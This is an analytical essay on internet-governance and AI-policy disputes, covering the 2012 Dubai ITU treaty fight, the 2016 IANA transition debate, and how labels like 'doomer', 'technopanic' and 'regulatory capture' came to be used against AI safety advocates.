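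On 5 December, after the conference had begun, the House voted 397–0 for a second resolution, which the Senate had passed without objection in September. Its sponsors were Claire McCaskill, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, according to The Hill's *House approves resolution to keep Internet control out of UN hands* (2012). The resolution called on the government to keep promoting "a global Internet free from government control".

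The vote looks a lot like the Senate's 95–0 vote for Byrd-Hagel before the Kyoto conference. Both times, lawmakers set out a position for American negotiators at a UN meeting. But the campaigners had a closer model in an earlier resolution on the internet. David Gross, who had co-led the US delegation to a UN summit on the information society in the previous decade, told the May hearing that Congress had passed a similar resolution then and that it had been very useful. Representative John Shimkus mentioned Kyoto at the hearing, but only as an example of a treaty that some countries had adopted and others had not.

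### What happened in Dubai

Delegates from 151 countries met from 3 to 14 December. Touré had promised that they would decide by consensus, without votes, and had called talk of an ITU takeover "simply ridiculous". Governments still submitted proposals about the internet, and under the ITU's rules the conference had to consider them.

WCITLeaks published a new Russian-led draft during the conference. Its backers soon withdrew it, according to The Moscow Times' *Internet Control Proposals Scrapped for Now* (2012). The Moscow Times' *Russia Resubmits Internet Control Proposal* then reported that Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan, Bahrain, Iraq and the United Arab Emirates had submitted a revised version. The United States, Britain and others kept the internet out of the treaty, but negotiators moved some of the language into a separate, nonbinding resolution.

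Late on the night of 12 December, the conference's chair, Mohammed al-Ghanim of the United Arab Emirates, asked for the "temperature of the room" on that resolution and declared that the delegates had adopted it. Many delegates did not know what had happened. According to the transcript of the next morning's session, ITU's *Plenary 12* (2012), New Zealand's delegate asked, "Did we have a vote?" and wanted the record to show that New Zealand had voted against. Al-Ghanim replied that there had been no vote, but that a large majority had been in favour. The Dutch delegate objected that this was not consensus either. In the following session, ITU's *Plenary 13* (2012), Italy's delegate said that most of the room had stayed silent.

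The resolution was mild. The delegates instructed Touré to keep taking steps for the ITU to play an "active and constructive role" in the development of broadband and of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society share decisions with governments. But they defined multistakeholder governance by citing a paragraph from a 2005 UN summit document. Pepper and Sharp point out that this paragraph gives an explicit role in internet public policy to governments and intergovernmental bodies, but not to companies or civil society. Several countries unsuccessfully asked for another paragraph, which recognised that existing arrangements had worked well.

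The delegations finally split over human rights. Western delegations supported a sentence in the preamble committing states to respect their human rights obligations. Sudan and Cuba, both under US sanctions, wanted the treaty to give states a right of access to international telecommunications. Opponents answered that human rights belong to individuals. On 13 December Iran called for a vote, which Pepper and Sharp describe as the conference's only official one, and the majority approved the right of access. Al-Ghanim declared the treaty approved, and the American, British and Swedish delegates said they would not sign.

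The usual figures for the outcome are correct. On 14 December, 89 countries signed and 55, including the United States, did not. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) gives the same total of 144 possible signatories; the other seven countries present were apparently not eligible to sign. McDowell later called the result "an 89-55 vote", but the figures are counts of signatures, and a country that refused that day could still join later.

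### How much of the takeover claim was true?

The wording of the treaty's disputed articles appears in ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed*, and Pepper and Sharp compare the final text with the earlier proposals. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Proposals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Names and addresses | Equal rights for states to manage them, including the power to take them back | Nothing on internet names or addresses; rules against misuse of telephone numbers |
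| Content | Rules on spam and information security | A sentence excluding content from the treaty; a vague request to limit unsolicited bulk messages |
| Payments | Compensation for network operators from content companies | No payment rule in the treaty; a resolution sending the question to an ITU study group |
| Companies covered | Any operator of telecommunications equipment, which could include many websites | "Authorised operating agencies", a new and disputed term |
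| The ITU's role | A definition of the internet in the treaty and state powers over it | The nonbinding resolution |

Some governments did try to extend state control over the internet. Verveer said reassuringly in May that no such proposal was pending, but that was no longer true by November. The contributor to CircleID thought the leaked draft proved that the campaigners "were not paranoid". But talk of "the UN" obscured the differences between its members. The United States also belonged to the ITU, and the states behind the Russian-led draft could not speak for the rest.

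McDowell claimed much more after the conference, telling Congress in February 2013 that Putin had "largely achieved his goal" and that 89 countries had given the ITU jurisdiction over the internet's "operations and content". That is hard to reconcile with the treaty, in which the same countries agreed that the rules "do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications". McDowell had a better point about the article on bulk messages, since a government could use it as an excuse to filter email. Pepper and Sharp shared that concern and could not see how a state would carry out the article without dealing with content. *Brief on Outcome of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013), by the digital-rights group Access Now, similarly concluded that the most threatening proposals had failed but that some of the new provisions might lend legitimacy to greater government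 authority.

The ITU had little power to enforce any of this. Verveer said at the hearing that countries attach very broad reservations to such treaties and that the ITU cannot make them comply. A majority in Dubai could adopt a text but could not bind the United States without American consent. The CircleID contributor noted that states also had no mechanism to make the naming and addressing bodies hand over their work.

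A treaty could still have mattered by making government control of the internet more respectable. China was already censoring the internet within its borders and didn't need the ITU's permission to continue. Verveer worried that a government might use new rules to claim other countries' help in keeping out unwanted content. *Internet Freedom in Peril* makes the related argument that even a nonbinding resolution would give "cover" to governments that wanted to wall off their citizens. These concerns are reasonable, but they fall far short of a UN takeover.

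McDowell had also predicted that the result would be "devastating" even if the United States stayed out of the treaty. The treaty took effect in 2015 for the countries that had joined, and ICANN continued to coordinate names and addresses. But McDowell was right that supporters of state control would be patient. In 2014 a Russian minister again called for a sovereign right to govern the internet in the "national information space", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says National Governments Should Control the Internet*. In April 2026 the Russian Federation (2026) proposed that ITU members prepare a position on internet policy for that year's plenipotentiary conference, the ITU's highest meeting.

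### Did the campaign stop it?

McDowell's biography at the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, credits his Wall Street Journal article with the congressional resolutions and with the "ultimate defeat" of the bid to regulate the internet. But in February 2013 he testified to Congress that the other side had mostly won.

The campaign probably helped. Verveer and Gross, who both had experience of such negotiations, thought a united Congress strengthened the American delegation. WCITLeaks let outsiders read and criticise drafts while delegates could still change them. The involvement of Google and the digital-rights groups showed that opposition extended beyond one party or one government.

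Other causes also contributed, though. Diplomats had turned back Russia's plan for an entirely new text before the May hearing, and European governments rejected the telephone companies' plan for their own reasons. The 55 refusals are also a poor measure of the campaign's success. Pepper and Sharp think that the late fight over states' right of access split the conference more than any other disagreement did, and that many of the countries that refused might otherwise have signed. McDowell likewise told Congress that many countries, including close European allies, had been willing to accept the treaty until Iran stepped in.

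## What was the "internet giveaway" of 2016, and did its predictions come true?

American diplomats argued in Dubai in 2012 that no group of governments should run the internet. Their opponents could reply that one government already had a special position, because ICANN kept the internet's central records under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The Obama administration let that contract lapse at the end of September 2016. Senator Ted Cruz and other critics of the decision called it the "internet giveaway" and warned that it would help Russia, China and Iran censor the internet.

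Cruz applied the case against UN control to a different kind of body. In 2012 both parties in Congress had defended rule-making by companies, engineers and civil society as the alternative to the UN. Four years later Cruz called those participants a "mini UN", according to the hearing transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Internet Freedom* (2016).

### What the contract covered

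The contract covered three record-keeping jobs called the IANA functions, after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. ICANN allocated large blocks of numerical internet addresses to regional registries, kept a public database of the codes that internet protocols use, and handled changes to the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com, .gov and .ca.

When someone types www.gao.gov into a browser, a root server gives the location of the servers for .gov, and those servers give the location of the servers for gao.gov. The root zone covers only the first step, so it has no entry for gao.gov or its pages.

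Suppose the operator of .ca, Canada's domain, replaces one of the servers that answer queries about .ca names. The root zone must then show the new server's address. GAO's *Department of Commerce--Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016), a legal opinion from Congress's audit office, and slides from NTIA (2014), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the contract, explain how such a change worked before the handover:

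1. The operator of .ca sent a request to ICANN.
2. ICANN processed the request under globally agreed policies and forwarded it to NTIA, with a copy to Verisign, the company that maintained the file.
3. NTIA asked four questions. Did the request arrive securely? Did it include the standard information? Had ICANN certified that it followed its own procedures? Did it ask for authorisation?
4. If the answers were yes, NTIA authorised Verisign to make the change.
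5. Verisign ran technical checks, edited the file and notified NTIA and ICANN.
6. Verisign put the new version on distribution servers, where the operators of the 13 root servers could collect it.

Since the handover, the operator of .ca has sent its request to an ICANN affiliate, which passes it straight to Verisign. ICANN and Verisign's *Root Zone Administrator Proposal* kept the existing system but replaced NTIA's authorisation with a step that only authenticates the request. Lawrence Strickling, the head of NTIA, told Cruz's hearing that the new system had made no errors in more than 90 days of tests. ICANN now supervises the affiliate under a contract, much as NTIA used to supervise ICANN.

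NTIA's part was small. It usually finished its checks in less than a day, and it did not judge whether a change was a good idea. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*, published a month before the handover, reports that NTIA had never refused a change.

NTIA did have some power in reserve, however, because it could offer the contract to another organisation. Berin Szóka, the president of the free-market think tank TechFreedom, told the hearing that it had nearly done so in 2012, and he thought this threat had kept ICANN in line. A commenter on CircleID's *NTIA Reveals How It Manages the Root Zone* argued that NTIA could also have ignored ICANN and sent Verisign instructions of its own. The Congressional Research Service says the contract reassured internet users by serving as a "backstop" in case ICANN went bankrupt or fell under the control of a single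 interest.

Abroad, the contract mattered mainly as a symbol. Strickling said other governments used it as an excuse to demand a role for themselves, since the United States already had one. Successive administrations had planned to end that role since the late 1990s. Becky Burr, who led the team behind the 1998 policy, testified that the Commerce Department had stepped in only temporarily, when engineers could not win enough support from businesses and other users for their own plan.

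### From the announcement to the hearing

NTIA announced on 14 March 2014 that it intended to give up its role. It asked ICANN to organise a plan and said it would reject any plan that replaced NTIA with governments or an intergovernmental body.

At first, many members of Congress wanted to examine the handover more than to prevent it. In December 2014 Congress barred NTIA from spending money to relinquish its role that fiscal year, and later extended the ban through September 2016. In June 2015 the House voted 378–25 for a bill that would have given Congress 30 legislative days to review the final plan, but the Senate did not pass it. That October, *Congress Must Approve Transfer of IANA Function to ICANN* (2015), a contributor's article on CircleID, urged President Obama to submit the deal to Congress and explain why keeping the root zone would harm American interests.

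Other opponents wanted to stop the handover altogether. Richard Manning, president of the conservative advocacy group Americans for Limited Government, told a Senate committee in May that without US oversight a free and open internet would "certainly become a thing of the past" (Manning 2016, *Testimony of Richard Manning*). On 8 June Cruz introduced the Protecting Internet Freedom Act, which would have kept NTIA in its role unless Congress passed a law expressly releasing it. NTIA approved the transition plan the next day.

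Cruz, who chaired the Senate hearing on 14 September, asked the audience to imagine an internet with the speech codes of an American private university, the hate-speech laws of Europe or the political repression of China. He also presented three critics from outside the Republican Party as evidence that opposition was bipartisan. One was The Washington Post's editorial board, but Strickling pointed out that its editorial predated the transition plan. Another was Delaware's secretary of state, but Senator Chris Coons of Delaware said the secretary's complaint was about the domains .inc and .llc, not the transition.

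The angriest exchange was about the spending ban. Cruz told NTIA's employees that they risked up to two years in prison for working on the transition. Strickling replied that the ban only stopped NTIA from giving up its role, and that Congress had told NTIA to review any plan. Cruz objected that this instruction came from a committee report on a bill that never became law. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the official statement accompanying the 2014 spending law repeated the committees' language on the subject. Ermert (2016), in *‘High Noon’ Showdown Hearing In US Over Internet Control*, described the hearing as an attempt to scare NTIA away from the transition.

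The Heritage Foundation wrote a white paper on the transition with Szóka and Paul Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official. The day before the hearing, Verisign's general counsel sent the two men a letter objecting to the paper's statements about the company. Cruz called the letter an attempt to stifle speech and a glimpse of how Verisign and ICANN would behave without government authority over them. Szóka agreed that it was a threat, but reminded Cruz that it came from Verisign, not ICANN.

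Donald Trump, then the Republican candidate for president, came out against the transition on 21 September. Cruz endorsed Trump two days later, after a bitter primary contest, and gave Trump's position on the internet as one of his reasons. *How stopping the Internet giveaway helped unite Trump, Cruz and GOP* (Romano, 2016) credits the issue with helping to unite the party. Romano worked for Manning's group and had an interest in saying so, but Cruz's statement gives the claim some support.

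That unity did not produce a law blocking the transition. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, left the block out of a stopgap spending bill, which Congress passed on 28 September.

### How good were the arguments?

**Censorship by Russia, China and Iran.** Governments could only advise ICANN's board, and the United States alone could block their formal advice. Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, an online-business trade group that helped design the plan, listed further protections. The board could reject even unanimous advice with a 60% vote. If it accepted the advice, ICANN's other participants could challenge the decision before an independent panel and, as a last resort, dismiss the whole board.

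The critics were right that the plan changed the position of governments. It made their formal advice harder for the board to reject, but also harder to give. Dawn Grove, a lawyer for the maker of Ping golf clubs, complained that a simple majority of the board could no longer reject the governments' unanimous advice. But the governments' committee had previously been free to switch to majority voting, and the new rules made that pointless by giving special weight only to unanimous advice.

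Manning's best example was .xyz, a top-level domain open to anyone. He said that in 2015 China had demanded that the operator of .xyz refuse 12,000 words as domain names, including "liberty" and "democracy". Such a demand does put pressure on a company that wants Chinese customers. But China made it while the US contract was in force, so the contract did not protect against it.

Cruz also had some evidence for his suspicions of ICANN's leaders. Fadi Chehadé, its previous chief executive, had gone on to co-chair an advisory committee for China's World Internet Conference. In February 2014 Chehadé told the French Senate about plans for a "parallel legal international structure, maybe in Switzerland, for ICANN". Coons suggested that Chehadé was describing a rival organisation, but the words "for ICANN" make that reading difficult. Göran Marby, Chehadé's successor, said ICANN had no intention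 of moving, but he would not tell Cruz there was no chance of it.

**Loss of First Amendment protection.** Cruz correctly said that the First Amendment restrains American governments and not private corporations, and Strickling agreed. Cruz then suggested that NTIA would step in if ICANN removed a website for its political content. Strickling answered that no part of the US government, including NTIA, had a role in who got domain names below the top level or what they published.

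Romano made a narrower and better argument. If the Commerce Department had approved a root zone change that censored someone, the victim could perhaps have sued the government, but nobody could bring that suit against ICANN. This difference might matter for a top-level domain with a controversial name, and Rosenzweig told the hearing about disputes over .gay and .islam. Being able to sue the government would not protect an ordinary website, because the root zone does not list individual websites.

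**Giving away government property.** The Constitution leaves the disposal of federal property to Congress. Rosenzweig's *Legal Limits on the Transfer of Control to ICANN* quoted an earlier official finding that it was uncertain whether a transfer of control would include any such property. Cruz and three other Republicans asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to re-examine the question.

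GAO thought it unlikely that the root zone was government property. It found no federal patents or copyrights in the root zone file, which, like a telephone directory, is a list of facts. Anyone can copy it, and nobody seems to have a right to exclusive possession. Manning had pointed to a clause making all "deliverables" under the contract government property, but GAO identified these as paper copies of reports and data, which the government would keep. The government did own a right to ICANN's work under the contract, but letting the contract expire would not give that right away.

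GAO's opinion was cautious. No court had decided the question, and GAO could not find some of the contracts from the 1970s to the 1990s. In *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on GAO Report*, Strickling (2016) made the opinion sound firmer than it was by saying GAO had "concluded" that the transition involved no transfer of property requiring congressional approval.

Szóka argued that GAO had missed the best case for a property right. He said that anyone could copy the root zone, but the government had always been able to stop others from administering the authoritative version, which everyone's computers rely on. Burr replied that the government had acquired only a limited and temporary right, through an agreement with the company that then ran the root zone file. Law professor Michael Froomkin, quoted in CircleID (2016), similarly described the government's interest as a contractual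 veto over changes to a file on a privately owned machine.

**Risk to .gov and .mil.** In June 2016 ICANN promised in a letter not to transfer either domain without NTIA's written approval. Senator Chuck Grassley asked why NTIA had settled for letters instead of a binding contract. Strickling said a contract might wrongly imply that ICANN had rights over the domains. That is a reasonable legal worry, but without a contract the government had to rely on ICANN's promise and on the consequences ICANN would face for breaking it.

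### The states' lawsuit

On the night of 28 September the attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada sued to stop the handover. Ken Paxton of Texas called it "lunacy" to trust authoritarian regimes with the internet's freedom, according to the Texas Tribune's *With Lawsuit, Paxton Joins Cruz Fight Over Internet "Giveaway"*. *The ICANN and IANA Transition End Game II* (Rosenzweig, 2016) reported that the court would hear the states on the afternoon of 30 September, hours before the contract lapsed at midnight.

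TechFreedom's *Lawsuit Raises First Amendment, Constitutional Concerns* sets out the states' five claims. The states argued that NTIA was giving up government property without Congress's permission, and that it had no statutory authority to hand over its responsibilities. They said it was turning a public forum into a private one without a guarantee of free speech. They also accused it of failing to respond properly to public comment, and of interfering with their contracts for .gov names by not securing the domain.

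TechFreedom supported the suit but did not want NTIA to stay in the chain of approvals. Szóka proposed ending NTIA's part in editing the root zone at once while keeping NTIA's right to offer the contract to someone else. That would have given ICANN a reason to finish its reforms on free speech, government influence and its legal home, and Congress could have voted on the rest later. Rosenzweig, who also favoured the transition in principle, wanted a trial period. He told the hearing that the software had passed its tests but that nobody had yet tried the new rules for controlling ICANN's board.

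This was the most careful case against the 2016 timetable, and it did not depend on a takeover by Russia or China. DelBianco answered that a delay could undo the reforms. ICANN's board and various governments had accepted them as a package, and some would try to get better terms if negotiations reopened.

Technology companies, trade groups and engineers opposed the suit in a joint court filing, the Internet Society's *IANA Amicus Brief* (2016), which they wrote less than 24 hours after hearing of the case. The signatories included Mozilla, Access Now and an association of 40 large internet companies. They argued that the states had misunderstood the technology, that the harms were speculative, and that a delay would help authoritarian governments make their case for ITU control. Like Strickling, they overstated GAO's opinion by saying it had found the property claim false.

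The signatories conceded that ICANN's staff could technically delete .gov, .mil or even .com from the root zone, but said that fear of the reaction, rather than the US government, prevented this. If ICANN deleted a domain without its operator's consent, network operators would stop trusting the root zone and find someone else to coordinate names. Even the Soviet Union's domain, .su, still worked a quarter of a century after the country ceased to exist.

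On 30 September, the judge refused to stop the transition. In the written order, the judge explained the decision only by referring to "the reasons stated on the record", so the order does not show which of the states' claims failed or why.

### The record since 2016

The predicted censorship through the root zone has not happened. The clearest test came in 2022, when Ukraine's government, which had a great deal of Western sympathy after Russia's full-scale invasion, asked ICANN to revoke Russia's top-level domains. ICANN refused to use the root zone this way, saying it had to stay neutral and had no authority to impose sanctions.

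ICANN did not move to Switzerland either. It is still a California corporation, and the state has used its authority over ICANN. In 2020 California's attorney general urged ICANN to block a private equity firm from buying the company that runs .org, and ICANN's board blocked the sale two weeks later. So the government with the most visible influence on ICANN in that dispute was American. The US government still controls .gov and .mil.

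Manning's broader forecast is harder to judge. Freedom House's ratings of internet freedom around the world, which both Cruz and Strickling cited, have kept falling. But Strickling told the 2016 hearing that they had already fallen for five years in a row while the US contract was in force. Governments mostly censor by ordering local companies to block sites or by arresting people for what they post, and the contract never affected either practice.

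The moderate critics' predictions held up better. ICANN's board did not approve the unfinished reforms, including those on human rights, until November 2019, three years after the handover. ICANN's participants have never dismissed the whole board, so nobody knows how well that last protection would work. Rosenzweig's complaint that the plan was untested is still partly true.

In June 2018, under Trump, NTIA asked the public whether the transition should "be unwound" and, if so, how. The Internet Society and major technology trade groups opposed the idea, and NTIA did not pursue it. This does not prove that Trump's officials thought the fears were baseless, because the transition was very hard to reverse, as Szóka had warned. ICANN would have had to agree to a new contract.

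Supporters of the transition also predicted that refusing to complete it would be a gift to authoritarian governments, which nobody can test because the transition went ahead. They hoped completing it would weaken the case for UN control. Russia still makes that case at the ITU, but it has not won. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly completed WSIS+20, a review of internet governance twenty years after the UN's World Summit on the Information Society. Its members again endorsed a shared role for governments, companies, civil society and engineers. They made the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting that cannot make rules, a permanent UN body, and they left the root zone with ICANN.

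## How did "doomer" become the standard charge against AI safety?

Opponents of climate policy called people who warned about climate change "alarmists". In October 2026, *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (Moran, 2026) made the same charge about AI on the conservative site PJ Media. But the usual word for someone worried about AI is "doomer", which people worried about oil had earlier used for themselves.

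### From oil to AI

In the 2000s some people believed that world oil production would soon peak and that industrial civilisation would collapse as production declined. Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) is by a former believer. After learning how heavily modern farming depends on fossil fuels, the writer began to expect billions of deaths from hunger and war, and "became a doomer". The writer distinguished fatalists, who had given up, from "powerdowners", who hoped people could learn to live on less energy.

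Outsiders used the word with less sympathy. In *Meet The Doomers*, Bull (2009) shared a Toronto Star report about two survivalists. The report called the writers James Howard Kunstler and Matt Savinar "high priests of the doomer set". In October 2010, the blog Bountiful Energy (2010) complained that "oil doomers" thought collapse was inevitable and had inspired people to hoard food.

The word then came to describe people in despair about the climate. In 2018 users of the forum 4chan drew the "doomer" as a young man who had stopped trying. In 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on the essay made the word more widely known. Some of the sharpest critics of climate doomers wanted stronger climate policy. The climate scientist Michael Mann complained that such despair would lead to the same inaction as denial.

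People discussing AI already used the word "doom". The term P(doom), meaning the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, seems to date from a 2009 comment on the online forum LessWrong. It became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. On 2 April 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked whether he counted as a "doomer" if he doubted that robots would take over but feared that misinformation would undermine democracy. So people were already applying "doomer" to AI, but they hadn't agreed on what it meant. It isn't clear whether they took the word from the oil and climate forums or formed it from "doom".

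Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, answered Marcus that month in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*. She thought Marcus was not a doomer, because a doomer had to meet all six of her criteria. These included making up scenarios of extinction, offering no evidence for them, having read or watched too much science fiction, and asking for money. The policy analyst Adam Thierer added a seventh, ignoring trade-offs. Weiss-Blatt judged that Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, met all seven.

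By this definition, nobody with evidence can be a doomer, so calling someone a doomer means claiming that they have no evidence, which is the point in dispute.

The word's meaning had also nearly reversed. A typical oil doomer thought collapse was unavoidable and stocked up on food. Most people who now attract the label think an AI catastrophe is avoidable, which is why they want laws. One of them is Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argues that the right choices can make the risks very small.

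By 2026 some writers were using the label against a political party or wing. Sexton (2026), in *Doomerism is Driving the Left Toward Socialism*, connected it with fears about AI and the economy. Others aimed it at the industry. Bolt (2026), in *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy*, reported one such criticism from an executive at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Marcus objected in June 2026 that people who use the label dismiss concerns that the left and right share.

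Some critics of AI panic have supplied good evidence for Marcus's point. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) list writers whose rhetoric they find extreme, including two who don't fit the picture of a left-wing movement. Peggy Noonan is a conservative columnist at The Wall Street Journal who once wrote speeches for President Reagan, and Michael Cuenco, of the journal American Affairs, called for an indefinite ban on AI to protect people's economic security.

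### Technopanic

That list comes from a May 2024 primer on "technopanic", a term critics use when they think public fear of a technology exceeds the evidence. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues took their definition from a 2013 law-review article by Thierer about the internet. He examined fears about online predators, privacy and cyberattacks, and warned against restricting information technology because of hypothetical harms. The borrowing is documented here, since Thierer carried the concept from one dispute to the other and the primer cites his earlier article.

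The argument is that frightening forecasts attract more attention than measured ones, so journalists and campaigners compete to frighten people, and legislators respond with broad restrictions. The harm these restrictions do is hard to see, because nobody misses a medicine or a company that never existed. On this view, a sensible legislator would discount the most dramatic claims and ask for evidence before restricting anything.

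Weiss-Blatt and colleagues traced the news coverage to show that this had happened with AI. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, argued that one of the company's language models was sentient. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Open letters about existential risk followed that spring, and by June the cover of Time read "THE END OF HUMANITY". Newspapers that had recently reported worries about copyright and students' essays were now printing extinction scenarios.

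Their most striking example is Yudkowsky, who in 2022 put humanity's chance of survival at zero. A year later he proposed in Time that governments close the large computing centres that train AI, agree on a worldwide limit and be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". Weiss-Blatt shortened this in *The AI Doomers' Playbook* to the claim that "data centers should be bombed". The primer quotes the passage at length, and in it the airstrike is a way to enforce an international agreement against a country that stays outside it. Even so, Yudkowsky accepted some risk of nuclear war, which few governments would regard as moderate.

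Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that AI systems "can pose real threats" and that many critics discuss them calmly, so their position is more careful than the label "doomer" suggests. They propose to recognise a panic by signs such as talk of apocalypse, allusions to *The Terminator* and calls for sweeping controls, perhaps including "global government control". These signs identify a style of writing but don't show whether the forecast is any good, because someone with good evidence of an approaching catastrophe would also talk about catastrophe and ask for sweeping controls.

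Many early fears about the internet were exaggerated, which is a fair reason to be cautious about the next alarm. But the people who feared online predators were mostly parents, politicians and reporters, while some of the gravest warnings about AI come from those who build it. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released. Those employees may be mistaken, and they may have absorbed the mood of their workplaces, but newspapers' preference for bad news doesn't explain their opinion.

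The argument had reached the White House circle by September 2026. In a CBS News interview about the companies' warnings, Trump's adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, said, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

### Baptists and bootleggers

The technopanic argument is about how fear spreads and doesn't explain who gains from it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered an answer in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using an idea that the economist Bruce Yandle had published forty years earlier. In parts of the American South, Baptists publicly supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close.

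Andreessen applied this to AI. The Baptists were people who sincerely believed that AI might destroy humanity. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government licensed a few large AI companies and shut out startups and free, open-source software. Andreessen also distrusted people whose salaries or grants depended on fear of AI. He expected the bootleggers to win, because they are practical people who know what they want from a law. His example was the banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, which was meant to deal with banks that were "too big to fail" but left the biggest banks bigger.

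The argument is strong because it doesn't require anybody to lie. A researcher and a company can both be honest about the danger, and the law can still end up protecting the company. The argument also gives legislators a reason to check the text of a proposed rule for clauses that favour large firms.

Andreessen's argument about bootleggers does not establish whether the danger is real. Closing liquor shops on Sunday may reduce drunkenness even though a bootlegger profits. The argument also applies to opponents of regulation. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI startups, which stand to gain if Congress imposes no costs on them. By the same reasoning, sincere defenders of free enterprise might be giving cover to investors.

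Yandle and Stuart Buck had already applied this argument to climate policy in 2002. They used it to explain support for the Kyoto Protocol, with environmentalists as the Baptists and companies that expected to profit as the bootleggers. The energy company Enron, for example, did lobby for Kyoto in the hope of making money by trading emission permits. But Andreessen introduced the idea with the example of Prohibition and presented it as a general observation by economists. He could have taken it from a textbook on regulation, so its earlier use against Kyoto does not show that he borrowed it from the climate dispute.

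### Sacks and regulatory capture

In October 2025, Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", turned the general suspicion into an accusation against one company. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

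The evidence was Anthropic's record on legislation. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) recounts that the company had called a proposed moratorium on AI regulation "too blunt" and had endorsed a major California AI bill after that proposal failed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had defended Anthropic and that Amodei had rebutted the claims.

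Anthropic's best reply is that the main duties in the California law, SB 53, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so most startups are exempt. A firm that wanted to crush small rivals would be unlikely to ask for that threshold. Sacks could answer that legislators could easily extend the law to smaller firms later, and that dozens of states might each pass their own version.

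Over the following year Sacks widened the charge. In August 2026 he said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers and are known for slow queues. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. On 12 September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and the heads of several rivals backed him. Sacks responded two days later that companies need no permission from Washington to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*.

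That is a fair challenge to anyone who asks for a law before changing their own conduct. But a company that slows down alone may just hand the lead to a competitor that doesn't. VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei as answering that only a law can ensure "universal compliance". Anthropic has also slowed down somewhat on its own. Amodei confirmed in November that it had pushed back releases and delayed training its next model by six weeks.

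Sacks also questioned how the September debate had begun, suggesting that the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had been "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Climate scientists faced a similar accusation about their motives in the "Climategate" affair. Coxon's concerns could be correct even if someone had arranged the timing of the resignation.

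Sacks, who by then co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, made the clearest version of the capture argument at the end of November, in reply to Amodei's outline of possible legislation. Amodei's plan included mandatory risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators inside the companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. The government could also block dangerous training or releases. Sacks replied that these were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

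If the tests and audits for one family of models cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. Sacks added that a large laboratory sells a single family of models and pays once, whereas businesses are now building many small custom models, each of which might need its own assessment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had made a similar point in July about proposals for certification, noting that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

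The strength of Sacks's objection depends on who must comply. Amodei proposed legislation for frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, and a threshold based on revenue or computing power could leave out the small custom models that Sacks described. But as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Exempting small models would leave that danger unaddressed, while including them would make Sacks's objection much stronger. Accusing Amodei of bad faith doesn't help legislators choose between these options.

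A slowdown could also help the leading companies by preserving their lead, which no exemption would prevent. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic cannot afford to lose its place in an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps growing at its present pace.

People who favour regulation share some of this suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doubted that the industry should police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both writers see the danger of capture as a reason for the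 public to write stricter rules. Sacks's conclusion also depends on the belief that a captured law would be worse than no law.

### When the industry itself spreads the fear

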